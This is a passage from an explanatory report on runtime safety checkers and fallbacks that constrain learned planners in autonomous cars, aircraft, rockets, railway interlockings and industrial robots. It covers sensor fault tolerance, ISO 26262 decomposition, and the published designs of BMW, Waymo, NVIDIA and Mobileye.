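For the second of these, the checker may permit only actions that are safe in every situation the sensors haven't excluded. Better sensors exclude more situations, so the checker can permit more actions. Poorer sensors make the car less useful but no less safe, provided the checker has estimated its uncertainty correctly.

That estimate is easy to get wrong. Suppose a checker relies on 13 quantities, such as the gap, the speed and the slope, and uses a range for each that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges contain their true values only 51% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires wider ranges, which make the checker intervene more often.

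Some engineers may accept a small, known risk instead of requiring an action that is safe in every possible situation. The car could then drive past more paper bags, but the engineers would have to estimate how often the object is a rock. The theorem still applies to any checker they build.

### Corrupted measurements

Wan and colleagues assume that errors are random, which is a mild case. A faulty sensor or deliberately altered data can be wrong in any way. Al-Eryani works out when a checker can still be relied on despite such errors. His main results are for a linear model of the machine and measurements without ordinary noise.

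Suppose up to *q* sensors may report anything. A checker can keep the machine safe, and interrupt the planner only when the machine is actually close to danger, if the sensors left after removing any 2*q* of them still determine the machine's state. If each sensor measures the gap to the van directly, the car needs three sensors to tolerate a bad one. With only two, the checker might read 60 metres from one and 30 from the other and have no way to tell which was right.

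The aircraft on Qantas flight 72 had three units supplying angle-of-attack data, enough to tolerate one bad sensor. Its designers also worried that two could be wrong together, but by the same rule, tolerating any two bad sensors requires five.

Al-Eryani shows that the condition often has to hold only for the quantities in the safety rule, because the checker only has to determine whether the machine is on the safe side of the limit. For the stopping rule, the checker needs the car's speed and the gap ahead, but not the position of every vehicle nearby.

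Engineers may also know in advance which sensors could be corrupted. In a group of cars that share their positions by radio, as in the KARYON project, the radio messages are less trustworthy than a car's own radar. If data from the trusted sensors alone is enough to determine whether the car is safe, the car is not endangered even when every other source is wrong at once. One or two well-chosen trusted sensors may therefore protect the car better than many additional untrusted ones.

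If none of these conditions holds, the checker can still avoid missed hazards by considering every state that is consistent with its data. With readings of 60 and 30 metres and a stopping distance of 37.3 metres, it would treat the shorter gap as possible and brake. This is safe as long as the true state is among those it considers. Ordinary sensor noise may cause the checker to exclude the true state, and engineers have to include the chance of that error when they calculate the risk.

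The drawback is that a bad sensor can make the car brake for no reason. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because a faulty sensor signs its wrong readings too.

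## What builders and regulators have chosen

Carmakers have had to choose designs without a complete solution to the perception problem. Several developers of self-driving systems now check a learned planner's output with a second layer, but have published little evidence that this layer is small or thoroughly verified. Rockets, railways and factory robots have used much simpler checkers for years.

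### Splitting an integrity level

ISO 26262 gives carmakers a practical reason to add a checker. Below its grades from A to D is QM, for "quality management", which covers parts that need only ordinary good practice. Through a method called decomposition, engineers can meet one strict requirement with two redundant parts and develop at least one of them to a lower grade:

| Original grade | Permitted splits |
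|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

A safety kernel fits the split into D and QM, with the checker at D and the complex component at QM. The two parts must be independent, so engineers have to show that no single fault, such as a failed power supply, can defeat both. They must still integrate and test the combined system to the original grade. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) reports earlier work in which a vehicle verified the independence of its subsystems while running, to make adding new components safer.

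*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. It uses a lane-keeping assistant to show where a simple division of this kind works. If the assistant suddenly turned the wheel hard, the driver couldn't hold it, so preventing this requires grade D. Engineers therefore put a limiter between the assistant and the steering motor. If the limit is 3 newton-metres and the assistant commands 20, for example, the motor applies 3. The limiter only compares two numbers, so it needs no camera and engineers can develop it to grade D.

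The assistant can still misread the lane and drift gently out of it, but the driver can correct that, so the lane-finding software can usually be QM. Werling and colleagues suggest that one such drift per 1,000 hours might be acceptable. A carmaker could confirm that rate with about 3,000 failure-free hours of driving.

This arrangement relies on the driver as much as on the limiter. The industry calls a system Level 2 if the driver must supervise it constantly, Level 3 if the driver may look away but must take over on request, and Level 4 if it needs no driver within its permitted conditions. Werling and colleagues explain that the arrangement fails from Level 3 upwards, because nobody is ready to correct a gentle drift. Every part that detects or reacts to a dangerous situation, including perception, then has to meet strict requirements.

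In one of their examples, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once in every 50 hours of driving. If the car doesn't react, it always hits the vehicle, and one collision in ten causes an injury of the most serious class. To keep such injuries below one per billion hours, the car can fail to react at most once in two million encounters. Yet ISO 26262 gives this hazard only grade B, and even software developed carefully to that grade can't guarantee that a sensor detects the vehicle.

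BMW's system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction when engineers can't make a hazard rare enough. They also recommend combining different sensors. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each encounter 1,000 pedestrians, and the camera misses none, the lidar one and the radar two. If the car brakes when any two sensors detect someone, and the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance of a miss is 1.1 in 100,000. Establishing this rate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters.

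The saving disappears if the sensors share a weakness. If all three failed together in one encounter in 10,000, the chance of a miss would be about ten times higher, and the 1,000 test encounters would have only a 10% chance of including such a case. Werling and colleagues initially assume that the sensors fail independently, and their framework also analyzes dependent failures.

### A fallback that can drive

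A checker for a driverless car also needs a fallback that can do more than limit the steering. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a simpler second channel that can stop the car or steer it to the roadside. If the second channel fails, the main channel would bring the car to a safe stop, because the car would otherwise be driving without protection.

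Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Carnegie Mellon patent, give a more detailed design:

1. The main planner proposes a path, while a simpler planner continually prepares an escape.
2. A checker tests the escape plan. If the new one is invalid or late, the checker uses the last good plan, provided it still suits the car's position and speed.
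3. The escape channel sets limits on acceleration, braking and steering, and a second checker rejects any main plan that exceeds them.
4. The car follows the main plan if it passes and the escape plan if it doesn't. If neither is valid, the car stops.

The design tolerates any failure of either planner, even a malicious one. The patent shows that engineers have worked out such a design, but not that anyone has used it in service.

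UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle, including its sensors, learned components and maintenance, and an independent assessment of that case. It neither requires nor forbids a checker. A developer who relies on one must argue that its rules cover the relevant hazards, that it won't fail together with the planner, and that the fallback reduces the risk. The developer must also collect data in service that could show these claims to be wrong. Even with a highly graded checker, the safety case must still address the planner.

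### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer then verifies these paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as a "hard backstop" that tests every path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo considers the layer essential for driving without a human driver.

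Waymo's layer differs from a safety kernel in two ways. It is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it probably isn't small enough to prove correct. It may also not be fully independent, because the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If this model missed a van, both the path and the signals could be wrong. Waymo doesn't explain in either post how it limits this risk, what integrity level the layer meets or what the car does when the layer rejects a path.

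By December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. The claimed reduction is evidence for the design as a whole, but Waymo doesn't publish how often the checking layer intervenes or how often those interventions are correct.

A learned layer might be unnecessary for some of these checks. *DriveReferee* (2026) compares two ways to judge whether a planned path would hit something or leave the drivable area. In both, a network first predicts a map of the surroundings from camera images. Then either a fixed geometric rule or a second network judges the path. Even with 66,385 training examples, the second network did no measurably better than the rule. The rule still depends on the learned map, however.

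### NVIDIA's parallel system

NVIDIA supplies driving software and computers to carmakers. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes the version in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. It runs an end-to-end system, a single learned model that turns sensor data into a driving path, alongside a "classical safety stack". TechInformed reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a "policy and safety evaluator" that returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low.

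This resembles Simplex, but much depends on how the evaluator measures confidence. If the evaluator relied on the learned model's own estimate, it would miss mistakes the model makes confidently, such as classifying a van as open road.

NVIDIA has published more about isolation. It says its vehicle operating system meets grade D and uses a hypervisor to keep failures elsewhere from reaching the vehicle's controls. The company also supplies rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking. As with a certified version of Linux, the operating system's grade doesn't cover the driving rules that run on it.

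The CLA had the best overall result in the 2025 tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety assessment programme. Those tests cover crash protection and driver assistance, so they don't measure how well the evaluator chooses between the two systems. A car with driver assistance can also hand control to its driver as a fallback, which a robotaxi can't do. According to NVIDIA's safety report, the system should do this if, for example, heavy rain affects the sensors, and should stop safely if it detects significant danger.

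### Mobileye's subsystems

Mobileye, which proposed RSS, treats errors in perception separately from errors in driving decisions. It says perception has a right answer, because a car is either ahead or it isn't, so engineers can measure how often the system is wrong. Whether to give way at a junction, however, is partly a matter of judgement. Mobileye therefore uses RSS to limit driving decisions and aims for "zero events", meaning that these decisions never cause a crash. It can achieve this only while the RSS parameters are accurate and perception supplies the correct positions and speeds.

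For perception, Mobileye uses one subsystem with only cameras and another with radar and lidar. It estimates the probability that both miss an object by multiplying their separate probabilities of missing it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had earlier applied this argument to three subsystems that vote. For the combined system to make a dangerous mistake only once in a billion cases, each subsystem could be wrong about once in 55,000, provided the errors were independent. Mobileye could then test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 examples instead of testing the whole system on a billion. As with BMW's sensors, these smaller tests would not be enough if the subsystems shared errors.

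Mobileye has also described how to choose between subsystems that disagree. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that braking whenever any one of three sensors signals a need to brake would triple the rate of unnecessary braking. A majority vote avoids this but works only for yes-or-no decisions, because three subsystems might propose three different paths. Mobileye's alternative has a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The car follows the primary system's plan if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's plan otherwise. The car therefore follows a wrong plan only if at least two of the three are wrong. This is the Simplex arrangement with a more capable fallback, but all three parts need good perception.

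Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, add that matching the human accident rate isn't enough. They also want the company to eliminate unreasonable risks and to state openly which risks it considers reasonable. For example, Mobileye would accept the risk of two tyres going flat at the same moment.

In May 2026, Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* page that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had certified its safety approach for Level 4. The certification is an outside opinion of the method and doesn't measure how the cars perform. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that Mobileye plans to start its own robotaxi service with about 100 cars in 2027.

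### The argument for end-to-end driving

Other developers put more trust in the learned model. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The companies say these networks can reason like a human. Supporters of this approach argue that engineers can't write rules for every situation, and that connecting many separate modules creates its own problems. Waymo partly agrees, and replaced many of its specialised modules with a few large models because the old arrangement had become too hard to maintain.

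Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found they didn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. It hasn't published the comparison, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start. The three rivals' use of end-to-end networks doesn't prove they reject checkers, because a developer can add a checker to such a system, as NVIDIA has done.

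*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a research survey, finds that most papers on end-to-end driving systems report better benchmark results but no formal guarantees. It predicts that a practical system will need something to monitor or limit the learned planner while the car is driving.

*SafetyNet* (2021) added a rule-based fallback to a learned planner and compared the planner with and without it in simulation. The fallback reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. It intervened mainly when the planned path left the drivable surface or overlapped another road user's predicted position. This suggests that a checker can correct many of a learned planner's mistakes, though a better planner would need fewer corrections.

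### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation has a standard written specifically for this design. ASTM International published F3269 in 2017 for drones with complex functions, and its 2021 edition extended the practice to aircraft in general. The standard describes four parts around the complex function:

- an input manager, which checks the data from sensors
- a safety monitor, which decides whether the aircraft is close to a limit
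- one or more recovery functions, such as climbing, circling or landing
- a switch, which selects the command that reaches the controls.

Developers have to assure these four parts to the level the hazard requires, but can assure the complex function less strictly. F3269 is voluntary. A manufacturer can propose it as part of its evidence, and the FAA or EASA decides whether to accept it for that aircraft.

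Both regulators already accept the underlying principle in DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software. It lets a monitored function take the software level that matches the effect of losing the function, rather than the effect of its worst malfunction. The monitor must meet the stricter level, detect the relevant failures and keep working when the function fails.

Suppose a learned autopilot could crash the aircraft by giving a wrong command, but switching it off would cause only a major problem because the pilot can take over. The autopilot would need assurance level A on its own, but if a level A monitor can switch it off, it might need only level C. This could especially help learned components, because the first joint standard for learning assurance will cover only levels C and D.

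The principle doesn't help if the aircraft can't fly without the function. An airliner with electronic flight controls would crash if it lost them all, so a monitor that switched them off could lower their level only if a fallback could fly the aircraft.

European drone rules focus on keeping the aircraft within its permitted area. If an escaping drone could endanger many people, the operator must show that no single failure would let it leave the safety buffer around that area. Developers must also follow a recognised standard when writing any software that could cause such an escape. An independent device that cuts the motors at the boundary can meet this requirement without anyone verifying the whole autopilot. The F-16's ground-collision system, which was flying before F3269 existed, still has the best service record in aviation.

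### Rockets, railways and robots

The pattern is well established in three other fields, where the checker needs only a few measurements:

| System | What the checker tests | Fallback | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous flight termination on rockets | Whether the rocket, and the place where it would fall, stay within set limits | Stop the engines or destroy the rocket | Separate computers, navigation sensors and batteries |
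| ELEKTRA railway interlocking in Austria | Whether a command to a signal or a set of points would break a safety rule | Refuse the command and keep trains at red signals | A second channel with its own rules, written in a different language |
| Industrial robot safety controller | The arm's speed and position, and often its distance from people | Stop the arm and hold it with brakes | Duplicated safety circuits that the robot's task program can't change |

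**Rockets.** Range officers on the ground used to decide when to destroy a rocket that had gone off course. In May 2017, officers ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after ground equipment lost its tracking data, even though the rocket was on course. An onboard system can make this decision without relying on ground tracking. SpaceX first relied on one for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017 and has since used it on hundreds of flights.

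American rules require the onboard part of a rocket's flight termination system to have a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. A company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show this by testing alone, so it also has to rely on analysis and tests of components. The company also needs evidence that the fallback works, separate from the evidence for the checker. When SpaceX's first full Starship went out of control in April 2023, the checker correctly gave the command to destroy it, but the rocket didn't break up until well after the charges had fired. SpaceX then strengthened the system. Destroying a rocket is an acceptable fallback only because the rocket flies over areas cleared of people, and any crew would have to escape first.

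A railway interlocking prevents signals and points from sending trains into each other. In ELEKTRA, an interlocking that entered service in 1989, one channel works out which commands to send, and a second, the "safety bag", checks each command against rules such as never moving points under a train. The safety bag doesn't have to find the best route, so its rules are simpler. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, describes this technique. Railways suit it because the equipment reports where the trains are and a stopped train is usually safe. Decades of service show that the design is practical, but without a count of the dangerous commands it blocked, we can't tell how many accidents it prevented.

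A factory robot's safety controller doesn't need to understand the robot's task. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards her at 1 metre a second. The scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. In those 0.5 seconds she covers 0.8 metres and the arm covers about 0.3 metres, so the system must start reacting while they are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement errors. Factories have used such controllers for many years on robots whose task programs didn't need the same level of assurance.

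This protection works the same way if a language model writes the robot's plan, but the controller enforces only limits on movement. A robot told to tidy a workbench could put a bottle of solvent on a hotplate while moving slowly and staying far from everyone. To prevent this, a checker would need to identify the objects, so it would face the same perception problem as a car's checker. Car developers also keep language models away from the fastest decisions. Waymo uses one to interpret unusual scenes but considers it too slow for real-time control. Schwiger (2026) reports a similar separation at Mobileye in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

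A controller can fall back on cutting the power to a factory arm, but a humanoid robot balancing on two legs may fall on someone if its power is cut. To kneel or sit down safely, the robot needs working motors and balance software, which then become part of the trusted base. ISO has started work on a separate standard for industrial robots that have to balance.

NVIDIA offers a safety system called Halos for Robotics for robots that work outside cages. It argues that traditional safety methods, designed for orderly spaces, no longer suit these robots. itnews' *NVIDIA Unveils Halos for Robotics* reports that Agility Robotics will be the first company to use the system on humanoids, in factories and warehouses. This is an announced plan, and humanoids lack the long service record that factory arms have.
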